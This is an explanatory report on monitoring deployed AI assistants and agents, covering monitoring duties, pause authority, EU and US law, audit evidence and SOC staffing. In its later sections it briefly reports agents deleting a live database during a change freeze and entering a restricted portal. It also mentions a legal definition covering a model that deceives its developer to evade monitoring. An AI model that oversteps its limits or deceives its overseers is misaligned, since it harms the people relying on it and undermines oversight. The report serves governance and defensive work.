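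Suppose a software firm sells a shopping assistant to sixty retailers. When a customer reports a faulty kettle, the assistant says she can contact the manufacturer or get a refund from the shop. Then the provider updates the model, which now writes shorter answers and mentions only the manufacturer, so customers with a legal right to a refund don't get one.

| Company | What it can see | What it can change | Why it misses the problem |
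|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The requests it receives and the model's answers | The model and the classifiers around it | It looks for dangerous or abusive content, and these answers are polite |
| Application builder | Conversations and tool calls from all sixty shops | The shared instructions, the filters and the choice of model | It checks that the assistant is running and resists manipulation, and knows little about consumer law |
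| Retailer | Orders, payments, complaints and any conversations the builder passes on | Its policy, the assistant's access to refunds, and whether to use the assistant at all | It checks the refunds that the assistant makes, and these customers never receive one |

All three companies' monitors work as intended, and none raises an alert. The builder has the conversations but may not recognise the mistake, and the retailer, which could recognise it, may not have them.

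Rao and colleagues cite research which found that developers, hosts and providers each have only partial information. A developer may not know how people use its model unless a deployer monitors that use and passes on what it learns. Passing it on can be difficult because conversations may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent.

A complaint to the retailer's call centre might be the first sign of trouble. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. Whoever monitors the assistant therefore needs to hear about complaints, even if another department handles them.

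The Cloud Security Alliance tells every party to log and monitor a model's inputs and outputs, but each company may assume that another is reading the logs. The Alliance also recommends a table that assigns each control to a specific role and shows how to escalate a problem. For answers about legal rights, the table might assign the retailer's lawyer to write the test questions, the builder to run them after every update, and the retailer's analyst to receive any failures.

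The contract has to make this possible. The Alliance's list of terms includes how the supplier manages changes, what logging it provides, how it communicates about incidents, and the customer's right to audit it. In the kettle case, the most useful terms would be advance notice of a new model and prompt access to conversations. One small shop among sixty probably can't negotiate these, so it should look for a builder that already offers them.

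The Alliance also asks customers to review independent assessments of their providers and follow up any serious findings. An annual assessment could show that the builder never tests its updates, but would probably miss Tuesday's change.

### Where to put the monitoring team

Inside the retailer, somebody still has to receive the alerts. The table compares four arrangements.

| Where the work sits | Expertise | Independence | Speed |
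|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | Good at logs, investigation and containment, but may not know the refund policy | High, because it neither builds the assistant nor benefits from its sales | Fast at any hour, if it already works nights |
| Trust and safety team | Good at judging language against a policy, but less familiar with credentials and tools | Fairly high | Depends on its hours and its existing queue |
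| Product team | Knows the assistant and its recent changes best | Low, because it is judging its own work | Fast during office hours |
| Shared | Potentially the best | Depends on who has the final say | Slow if everyone has to agree first |

The need for round-the-clock cover is a strong argument for having the SOC monitor models. Keeping one person on alerts at all times takes 168 hours a week, or about four and a half people working 37.5 hours each. Allowing for holidays and sickness, that becomes five or six. A product team of eight can't spare that many people, but a SOC that already works around the clock can add AI alerts to its queue.

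The case for independence is also fairly strong. The Cloud Security Alliance says that assessors should be independent of the teams that develop and operate a system. Its advice concerns formal assessments, but similar conflicts of interest can arise in daily monitoring. An engineer who has promised that the new assistant will halve the refund queue may be slow to accept that it is misleading customers.

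However, the same engineer can often explain an alert fastest because she knows, for example, that the model changed on Tuesday. A SOC analyst who didn't know about the change might spend the morning looking for an intruder.

Sharing these duties between teams would probably suit most large deployers, provided that one person is in charge of each incident. The SOC could receive alerts and contain harm, with a product engineer on call to explain the system. The policy's owner would decide what an unclear rule means, and trust and safety staff would judge difficult wording. A small retailer without a SOC could give these duties to a finance manager, who didn't build the assistant and has a reason to care about wrong refunds. The retailer would also need automatic limits to contain harm overnight.

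### Who can pause the assistant

A participant in NIST's workshops asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Rao and colleagues list this as an open question in the field. A company has to decide who can act before an incident, because arguing about it during one can add to the harm.

Suppose an analyst sees signs on Saturday night that the assistant is sending refunds to the wrong accounts. She thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that it is. If so, the retailer is losing £2,000 an hour. Pausing refunds would cost £300 an hour in extra staff and lost sales.

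Leaving the assistant running has an expected cost of £600 an hour (0.3 × £2,000), while pausing it costs £300, so she should pause it. Pausing is cheaper whenever the chance of a real fault is above 15 per cent (£300 ÷ £2,000), so an analyst who waits until she is sure will usually wait too long.

If only the product owner can pause the assistant, she may want more evidence before doing so than the company as a whole should, even if she is honest. The £300 comes out of her budget and hurts her sales figures, while the finance department pays for the wrong refunds. She may also have approved the change that caused the fault, or be unreachable when a decision is needed.

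The retailer should therefore let the on-call analyst stop refunds without asking anyone. Few people can estimate a probability well late at night, so written triggers would help, such as any refund to an account that didn't pay for the order. These triggers matter as much as the authority to stop refunds. For example, in June 2026, on-call staff at OpenAI confirmed that an alert was real but still advised that a test could continue.

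Restarting a model is less urgent than stopping it, so a restart could require approval from both the product owner and someone outside her team. A manager should review every pause within a few hours, because an analyst who stops refunds every weekend for no good reason will cost the company money and lose its support. But if managers punish reasonable pauses that turn out to be unnecessary, analysts will stop making them.

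A retailer that buys its assistant also needs its own way to turn the assistant off. In the kettle case, the retailer should be able to remove the assistant from its website without waiting for the builder's support desk to open on Monday.

### How often to check, and who pays

Participants in the NIST workshops were also unsure how often to monitor. One asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Others wanted to know whether a schedule or an event should trigger a check. Researchers have also asked when to stop re-evaluating a model. Rao and colleagues report these questions but do not answer them.

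A team can choose how often to read conversations by comparing the harm a fault could do between checks with the time the checks take. If a fault can start at any time and the team checks once a week, the fault will run for three and a half days on average before anyone looks. If it misleads ten customers a day, that is 35 people. Daily checks reduce the average to five people. If each check takes two hours, checking daily takes twelve more hours a week, which is worthwhile if faults are common or serious.

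Checks after a change often find more problems for the same effort than scheduled checks. Reading twenty conversations about faulty goods on Wednesday morning would very likely have exposed the kettle problem. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that teams review alert thresholds both at fixed intervals, such as monthly or quarterly, and after a model update. They also want companies to set a target for the average time to detect an incident, and to take further steps, such as an outside audit, when they miss it.

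The workshops' findings on incentives help explain why companies often do less than this. Participants said that suppliers have little reason to build monitoring unless customers will pay for it, that competition rewards moving quickly, and that there are few incentives to report incidents. The incentives are worse in the kettle case. The retailer saves money each time the assistant wrongly turns a customer away, so it has no financial reason to look for the mistake until customers complain or a regulator asks.

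Participants also warned that the streetlight effect, which means searching where data is easy to find, can mislead a monitoring team. The retailer checks payments partly because payment records are tidy, but the wrong refusals exist only in conversations. Participants gave the same warning about Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. If a manager rewards analysts for closing alerts within ten minutes, they will close more alerts in that time, whether or not they have understood them.

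Participants repeatedly raised staffing and cost. They found it hard to hire qualified people or train existing staff, and one warned that an organisation without enough experts could end up with "blind spots and overconfidence". Human review adds to the cost, and long agent tasks are especially expensive to check, so some organisations may choose not to monitor at all. Rao and colleagues don't estimate what a typical company would have to spend.

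Many ordinary deployers use commercial products with a few AI features, and workshop participants asked when such a feature is too minor to monitor separately. A reasonable test is whether the feature can take an action or make a promise that binds the company. A tool that replies to customers needs its own monitor, but one that suggests email subject lines probably doesn't.

### What the law requires

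The European Union's AI Act puts some of these responsibilities into law. It can apply to a British retailer because its article on scope, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers that put AI systems into service in the EU, wherever they are based.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems but left many other rules in place.

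| Duty | Who has it | When it applies | Does it reach the refund assistant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid banned uses, such as recognising emotions at work | Providers and deployers | From 2 February 2025, with additions from 2 December 2026 | Only if the retailer uses it in a banned way |
| Help staff to understand AI | Providers and deployers | From 2 February 2025, with new wording since July 2026 | Yes |
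| Tell people that they are dealing with AI | Providers | From 2 August 2026 | Yes, if the assistant carries the retailer's brand |
| Disclose deepfakes | Deployers | From 2 August 2026 | Only if it produces them |
| Monitor high-risk systems, oversee them and keep their logs | Deployers | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Probably not |

The third duty can apply to a company that thinks of itself only as a customer. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that an organisation with its own branded chatbot counts as a provider for this purpose, even if another company supplies the model. The organisation must also make sure that software can recognise the chatbot's output as AI-generated, and will usually need its model supplier's help. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), systems on the market before 2 August 2026 have until 2 December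 2026 to comply with this marking rule.

#### High-risk systems

Whether the high-risk rules apply depends on what a system does. Legal 500 lists uses they cover from December 2027, including recruitment, workforce management, credit checks, education and critical infrastructure. From August 2028, they also cover AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Neither list includes AI that handles refunds for coffee machines.

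The same retailer might still have a high-risk system elsewhere. The high-risk systems listed in Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) include software that allocates tasks to employees or evaluates their performance, so a tool that assigns shifts could qualify.

Article 26 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, gives deployers of such a system several duties that resemble the work of an AI security operations team. They must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep the logs they control for at least six months. They must suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think using it as instructed may present a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The people who oversee the system must have the necessary competence, training and authority. The authority requirement supports the case for letting an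 analyst pause a system, since someone who has to ask the product owner first has little authority over it.

Mondaq confirms that the Omnibus keeps the requirement for competent overseers. Legal 500 advises companies not to expect another extension, because the new dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards appear. It also notes that a high-risk system in use before the relevant date generally comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A retailer relying on this exception will need good records of every change to its shift tool.

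#### Reporting incidents

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. Sidhu and colleagues summarise the deadlines as two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days in other cases. Serious incidents also include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so the shift tool might cause one if it gave pregnant employees fewer hours, even if nobody was injured. Under Article 26, the retailer would have to tell the provider immediately, and then the authorities.

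The start date for incident reporting is less clear than the other dates. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended article, which postpones three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems. Article 73, which contains the reporting duty, is in another chapter, so the general date of 2 August 2026 seems to apply to it. But the postponed sections include the rules that decide which systems are high-risk, so the duty probably has little effect before December 2027. A company with a borderline case should ask a lawyer.

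The retailer's overpayments would not count as a serious incident under the Act. But if its assistant sent customers' addresses to a stranger, the retailer might have to report it under data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally gives an organisation 72 hours to tell the regulator about a breach of personal data, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk.

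American state laws on frontier models apply to the companies that develop them. California's SB 53 requires these developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Sidhu and colleagues point out that California's definition of such an incident can include some events that have not yet harmed anyone, such as a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The EU's definition covers only harm that has already happened. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses California's definition. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits for large frontier developers from 2028. None of these three laws requires the retailer to report its refund problems, though it might eventually learn more about its supplier from an Illinois audit.

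### What companies disclose and what they do

A deployer choosing a model can compare what providers have published. Sidhu and colleagues read the safety and security frameworks of eleven developers and recorded whether each framework described certain practices explicitly, vaguely or not at all.

| Practice | Explicit | Vague | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for reporting security flaws | 8 | 2 | 1 |
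| Monitoring of users | 7 | 0 | 4 |
| Monitoring of outputs | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Channels for reporting problems | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Ways for staff to escalate concerns | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Ways to trace outputs after release | 2 | 0 | 9 |

About half of the developers described a dedicated framework for responding to incidents. OpenAI and Cohere each mentioned a response plan without explaining how it works. Microsoft gave more detail, including plans to call in extra crisis managers and forensic investigators.

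These counts measure what companies disclose, and Sidhu and colleagues say the counts don't reflect the full scope of what companies do. OpenAI's framework, for example, received only a "vague" rating for monitoring outputs, although the company has described its monitoring of coding agents in detail elsewhere. A company can also promise to monitor everything and still have a gap it hasn't noticed. A deployer can use the comparison to decide what to ask a supplier, but it isn't a safety ranking.

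An auditor needs evidence that a promised practice took place. The Cloud Security Alliance tells model providers to keep records such as logs, security configurations and output test results. Sidhu and colleagues' monitoring guidelines suggest further records that an auditor could request from a provider or deployer. At the retailer, an auditor might make the following requests.

| What the retailer claims | What an auditor could ask to see |
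|---|---|
| It checks every refund | The number of refunds and the number of checks on ten days that the auditor chooses |
| Its checks are accurate | The error rates it will accept, the rates it has measured, and the reason for each change to a threshold |
| It filters out only harmless alerts | The filtering rules and a sample of the alerts they removed |
| Nobody can secretly alter its logs | A test in which someone changes a copy of a log, and a list of everyone who has opened the real ones |
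| Its analysts can pause the assistant | The on-call rota and a timed drill on a Saturday night |
| It fixes the problems it finds | The owner and deadline for each problem, and the tests that followed the repair |

The auditor should choose the cases, because the retailer would offer its best ones. If 60 randomly chosen alerts all have a record of a timely review, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of alerts lack one. To find out whether the reviews were any good, she would have to read some of the conversations and reach her own verdicts.

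An internal auditor can usually read customers' conversations more easily and knows whom to ask, but she works for the company she is judging. An outside auditor is more independent but may see only what the contract allows. The retailer could use its own auditor for regular checks and hire an outside one after a serious incident or a major change.

To check a supplier, the retailer may have to rely on an independent assessor's report. The retailer should check whether the assessor tested the monitoring or only read the policy, and which dates and products the report covers. Regulators can sometimes demand more than a customer can. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) says the EU's AI Office can now carry out inspections and compel companies to provide information for certain systems built on general-purpose models.

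## How the work differs from conventional security operations

Someone who has run a SOC would recognise much of this work. Microsoft considers four principles of conventional incident response just as useful for AI. One person, not necessarily the best technical expert, commands the response, and everyone knows who that is. The team contains the harm before it finishes investigating. Staff escalate early without fear of blame, because a late escalation usually does far more harm than an unnecessary one. The team also tells people what it knows, what it suspects and what it is doing, because people tolerate a problem more easily than doubt about whether anyone is in control.

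The retailer could adopt all four without changes, though early escalation depends on good triage. One unnecessary call a month is a minor burden on the on-call manager, but a monitor that raises mostly false alarms could wake her every night.

The table compares the two kinds of work in more detail.

| Question | Conventional SOC | AI security operations |
|---|---|---|
| What does the team watch? | Sign-ins, network traffic, programs and files | The same, plus what a model read, wrote and did |
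| What counts as a violation? | Mostly access or activity that nobody authorised | Also permitted activity that breaks a policy, and harmful or misleading text |
| Does it take an attacker? | Often, though careless employees cause many incidents | Often not |
| Can the team replay the failure? | Usually for a software bug, rarely for a break-in | Often, but the result is a failure rate |
| What sets the severity? | Mainly which systems and data the incident affects | Also the subject of an answer and who relied on it |
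| What is a fix? | A patch, a new setting or a cancelled password | Also new instructions, filters or training, with less certain effects |
| What counts as success? | Finding and stopping attacks quickly | Also missing few violations and making fixes that last |

### Harm, severity and cause

Conventional teams classify harm by whether someone saw data they shouldn't have (confidentiality), altered it (integrity) or stopped a system from working (availability). Microsoft argues that some AI harms, such as dangerous instructions or content that targets a group of people, don't fit these categories, and that analysts will file them under "other" and lose useful information.

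Many harmful answers don't fit the conventional categories of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The assistant that told customers with faulty kettles to contact the manufacturer leaked nothing, altered no data and kept running. Harmful actions usually do fit. An agent that sends addresses to a stranger breaches confidentiality, and one that deletes a database damages integrity and availability. The retailer might therefore need only a few new categories, such as misleading advice about legal rights. Microsoft itself warns that a longer list of categories complicates triage and can confuse staff who haven't had enough training.

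Microsoft's second claim is that severity depends on context. Suppose the assistant says a product is safe to use two weeks after its date. If the product is coffee, the customer gets a stale drink, but if it is infant formula, a baby could become ill. Severity in conventional security depends on context too. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025), a survey of research on SOCs, lists the importance of the affected system among the things analysts consider during triage. However, a SOC can rank its computers by importance in advance, while the retailer can't list everything a customer might ask about, so its analyst has to read the conversation to judge severity.

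Microsoft's warning that investigators may never isolate a single defect also applies to conventional incidents. A break-in might depend on a convincing email, a reused password and an unpatched server.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested the causes that public reports gave for agent incidents. In one incident, Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database in July 2025, during a freeze on changes. The report attributed the deletion to the use of the same database for development and the live site. The researchers recreated the situation offline in two versions, one where the software's tests used the live database and one where they used a temporary one. Current models wiped the live data in about half of the sessions where tests used the live database, and in none of the 15 where they used a temporary one.

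The researchers built 108 replications of 96 incidents in this way. Agents using five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18 to 33 per cent of runs, compared with at most 1 per cent when the researchers removed the blamed hazard. The low rate was expected because they had checked that even an agent told to act recklessly would do no harm in the versions without the hazard. The higher rates suggest that the hazards made the harm possible but that most runs still avoided it.

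A warning that named the hazard and its consequence also reduced the harm for all five models, to 2 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Either a separate database or a good warning might have prevented the deletion, so it would be arbitrary to call the lack of only one of them the cause. This supports Microsoft's point, but a team can still find a reliable fix without settling what the cause was. Keeping live databases away from test software is ordinary security engineering, and it works whichever model the agent uses.

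### Replaying a failure

According to Microsoft, responders to a traditional incident can replay what happened, because the same input produces the same bad output. This is truer of software bugs than of break-ins, because a security operations centre can't make an intruder repeat an attack and has to reconstruct it from logs. Even some software faults appear only occasionally, for example when two programs write to the same file at once. Xiao and colleagues write that conventional responders often work with incomplete information and late or noisy alerts.

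AI failures are easier to study than conventional security incidents in one respect, because an analyst can rerun a situation with an agent a hundred times, but it is difficult to keep the conditions the same. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) lists several obstacles, including random variation in outputs, changes to the documents a model retrieves, hidden routing between models and updates by the provider. The paper concludes that existing forensic methods need to be extended for AI, not replaced.

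Even many runs may not show what happened in the original incident. Wang and colleagues couldn't see the companies' logs, and filled gaps in the reports with neutral assumptions. Their work therefore shows what current models do in a similar situation, and is weaker evidence of what happened inside Replit's system. That matters when a company has to defend its findings to a court or regulator. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) quotes a draft European code of practice that requires a root cause analysis, but requires a description of the harmful outputs and the factors behind them only "as far as possible".

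### The agent as an insider

Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm that Wang and colleagues studied, 62 involved no attacker. In those cases, the agents carried out their tasks but missed an ordinary hazard, so an analyst searching the records for an intruder or a hidden instruction would have found neither. The share without an attacker may be lower among all incidents, because companies can choose not to disclose attacks and the researchers counted only harm that agents caused through tools.

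SOCs already deal with harm caused by people with legitimate access. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) covers a survey of 600 chief information security officers by the security vendor Trellix. At companies that had insider incidents, an average of 43 per cent of those incidents came from careless or accidental acts by employees and other trusted users, 29 per cent from deliberate abuse, and 28 per cent from AI or other autonomous systems. Of all respondents, 78 per cent counted AI agents and machine accounts as insider risks.

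*We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a 2025 commentary by Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer for RUSI, a British defence think tank with no product to sell, compares AI to a human insider. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and argue that the definition still works if "person" is replaced with "entity".

The comparison fits the refund assistant well because the assistant had legitimate access to the payments system, and a £240 refund looks like normal work until somebody checks for an approval. Human intruders create the same difficulty when they use stolen accounts. ITPro's *Two-thirds of cyber threats still require manual resolution* reports a vendor survey by ExtraHop in which 38 per cent of respondents said a critical alert was delayed because the attacker's activity looked like legitimate work. Martin and Mercer would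 also use similar defences for people and AI, screening them before an organisation grants access and monitoring them afterwards.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) compares some agents to employees who have learned a subtly wrong version of the organisation's goals and behave well until they meet unfamiliar conditions. It calls the comparison "precise". The paper argues that no test before release can detect such an agent, but this is true only because its definition excludes any agent that fails a test. Testing can still catch a lot. Wang and colleagues rebuilt an incident in which an agent entered a restricted area of an Australian government health portal, and current models did the same in 14 of 15 runs.

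The comparison is much weaker for discipline. An employee may resist temptation because she could lose her job or go to prison. Earnest (2026), in *When AI agents go rogue*, an article for the security vendor OpenText, points out that agents don't feel deterrence. Hunt, in another vendor's article, *Bringing agents into the picture*, says they have no concept of appropriateness or company loyalty. Wang and colleagues' experiments give this view some support, because repeating a rule to the agents left most of the harm in place, while explaining the hazard and its consequence reduced it. The retailer can therefore improve its assistant's behaviour with better information, but it should enforce the refund limit in software.

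An agent has no debts or grudges for investigators to look into. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) attributes the risk from agents to their autonomy, whereas human insiders need motivation and have limited attention. An AI assistant with a faulty instruction can issue incorrect refunds all night without getting tired or nervous.

A company can run hundreds of copies of one agent. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that agents combine an insider's access with an outsider's ability to act at scale, which could overwhelm labour-intensive security methods. A manager who would interview an employee about a suspicious refund can't do the same for 10,000 agent sessions.

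One update can change every copy of an AI assistant overnight. Two years of good conduct are some evidence of how an employee will behave, but much weaker evidence for an assistant that has just received a new model. Updates also help with repairs, because the organisation can correct every copy at once and test the new version a thousand times before customers use it.

### Measuring whether the team works

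Help Net Security's *The metrics killing your SOC, and what to use instead* reports the argument of Dave Chismon, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that a SOC proves its worth only by detecting and responding to attacks in time. Counting closed tickets encourages analysts to dismiss alerts, and counting detection rules encourages them to write poor ones. Many SOCs still use such counts. Infosecurity Magazine's *Staffing Is Top SOC Challenge Even as AI Proliferates, Says SANS* reports that the number of incidents handled has been the most common SOC metric for ten years in surveys by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation.

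Chismon acknowledges that time to detect and time to respond are hard to measure when few attacks get through, so he recommends simulated attacks. An AI team may have plenty of violations to time, but it can't time the ones it misses. A SOC has this problem too, although some intruders eventually reveal themselves. In ExtraHop's survey, nearly 15 per cent of organisations didn't realise they were under attack until they received a ransom demand. If a model wrongly refuses a customer a refund, the customer may shop elsewhere without complaining, and the AI team may never find out.

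Suppose the retailer's assistant has 20,000 conversations about refunds in a month, and the monitor takes four minutes on average to detect a violation. Four other measures add information that this average leaves out.

| Measure | What the retailer finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 18,000 of the 20,000 conversations reached the monitor | 90% |
| Precision | Reviewers confirmed 80 of its 400 alerts | 20% |
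| Estimated misses | A random 1,000 of the 17,600 unflagged conversations contained 2 violations | About 35 |
| Fixes that hold | 9 of 12 faults repaired in the spring have not returned | 75% |

If violations were equally common in the 2,000 conversations that the monitor never received, there were about 13 more. The retailer therefore found 80 of roughly 128 violations, or 62 per cent, and the four-minute average covers only those 80. The estimate is rough because the sample contained just two violations, and the true share could plausibly be from 35 to 85 per cent.

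Managers need to read these figures together. Forrester's *An Actual Complete List Of SOC Metrics (And Your Path To DIY)* argues that for conventional teams, low detection accuracy can be good or bad depending on how quickly they detect attacks. Likewise, if the retailer's precision improves, a manager should check whether its estimated misses have risen.

Tracking the share of fixes that hold discourages a team from closing incidents too early. The retailer should count a fault as having returned if the same kind of violation happens again, even in different words. It should also retest old fixes whenever the model changes. This can be cheap. Wang and colleagues put the cost of rerunning their rebuilt incidents on a new model at $0.54 to $47.

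A conventional SOC could use all four measures, but it would have more trouble estimating how many violations it had missed. A reviewer can often tell from one conversation whether the assistant broke the refund policy, but can rarely detect an intruder from a randomly chosen line of a network log.

### Alert overload in existing SOCs

A SOC that takes on AI alerts may already have more alerts than it can handle. Habibzadeh and colleagues describe teams with large backlogs, many false positives, burnout and high staff turnover. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large SOC, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack.

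Most of the figures on uninvestigated alerts come from vendors. TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) takes its title from the main finding of a Ponemon Institute study commissioned by Crogl. ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* reports a survey by Dropzone AI in which 55 per cent of alerts went uninvestigated and only 2 per cent of organisations fully investigated every alert. The results are similar, but Crogl and Dropzone AI both sell AI to deal with the problem.

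Some vendor figures are inconsistent. ITPro reports that analysts in the ExtraHop survey spend 68 per cent of their day on triage and gathering data and 44 per cent on proactive work, which adds up to more than a whole day. SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026), sponsored by the vendor TandemTrace, calculates that a medium-sized organisation with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 analysts to spend ten minutes on each. However, *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports a median of about 100 alerts a day in a survey by another vendor, Prophet Security. At ten minutes each, 100 alerts would take about 17 hours, or roughly two analysts' working day. The survey's average was close to 1,000, so a few very large SOCs probably account for much of the overload.

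The retailer's grader would raise about 35 alerts for every 1,000 refund conversations, most of them false. At 1,000 conversations a day, a SOC that already receives 100 alerts a day would get about a third more. If it already leaves half its alerts unread, it will probably miss many of the new ones too, unless a manager sets aside time for them.

### Skills, staffing and reviewers' wellbeing

SOC analysts usually work in tiers. Habibzadeh and colleagues describe junior analysts who sort alerts, more experienced ones who investigate them, and experts who search for threats that triggered no alert. This kind of searching transfers well to AI security operations. According to Chismon, the most effective work in a SOC is forming a theory about a plausible attack and looking for evidence of it. An analyst on an AI team might suspect that the assistant refuses refunds more often to customers who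 write poor English, then compare its decisions on similar orders.

Other parts of the job need skills that a SOC may lack: reading policies closely, judging whether a sentence amounts to a promise, estimating rates from samples and designing repeated tests. People with these skills may be hard to recruit. Habibzadeh and colleagues cite industry estimates of 1.8 to 4 million unfilled cybersecurity jobs worldwide. In the SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), a sponsored survey with 444 respondents, 59 per cent of security leaders said management paid close attention to hiring and retention, but only 32 per cent of practitioners agreed. Meaningful work was the main reason people stayed, so a job spent clearing false alarms would probably be hard to keep filled.

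Some reviewers also have to read or watch disturbing material, which Microsoft says strains people differently from analysing malicious software or reading firewall logs. The best available evidence comes from content moderators, who review distressing posts for online platforms. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) studied 166 moderators who worked for international contractors, and a separate American sample of 45 people that included data labellers and technical support staff for comparison. About 26 per cent of the moderators had probable post-traumatic stress disorder, and 42 to 49 per cent had probable depression.

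These rates come from questionnaires, and people with symptoms may have been more or less willing to take part. But trained interviewers also found more severe post-traumatic symptoms among the American moderators than in the comparison group. Hours spent on distressing material mattered, but moderators who thought their workplace cared less about wellbeing also tended to be more depressed. However, depression could make someone judge a workplace more harshly.

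Testers who try to provoke harmful behaviour from a model may face an additional strain. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) points out that they often act out a role and help create the disturbing content, while content moderators only review it.

Gauthier and colleagues suggest limits on daily exposure, a supportive team and training in ways to cope. Microsoft recommends rotating staff, planned breaks and support from colleagues, and accepts that these measures leave fewer people available at any time. A manager should allow for this when deciding how many reviewers to hire. The retailer's analysts will mostly read arguments about coffee machines, but they need to know whom to call if a customer threatens suicide in the chat. A provider whose reviewers see violent or sexual abuse every day needs much stronger protection for them.

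### Extending the SOC or building a separate team

Phil Venables, a former security chief at Goldman Sachs and Google Cloud, argues that AI agents don't need a second, dedicated insider-risk programme, because the same question applies to people and agents: "What does it do, and should anyone care?" SC Media's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026), a column by the head of the vendor Above Security, reports his argument.

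A SOC is well placed to answer the first half. Its analysts can trace which account an agent used, what it opened and where the data went, and they can cancel its credentials. They can also recognise when an intruder has taken over an employee's account and is using her AI assistant, which a separate AI team might mistake for odd behaviour by the model. Many of the incidents that Wang and colleagues studied also need ordinary security fixes, such as keeping live passwords away from agents.

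The second half is harder for a SOC when the problem is what a model wrote. An analyst can know that the assistant mentioned only the manufacturer and still not know whether it misled the customer. A specialist team could develop that judgement and get better at sampling and repeated tests, but it would have to learn to investigate and contain incidents or call in the SOC to do so.

Most deployers would probably do better to extend the SOC than to build a separate team. The retailer could train two of its analysts to sample conversations and test fixes, give them protected time away from the alert queue, and have a lawyer or the policy's owner decide difficult cases. A separate team makes more sense for a large provider, which may have enough harmful content to keep specialist reviewers busy and enough staff to rotate them. That team should still share its records and on-call rota with the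 SOC, because an alert about a model's behaviour may be the first sign of a break-in.
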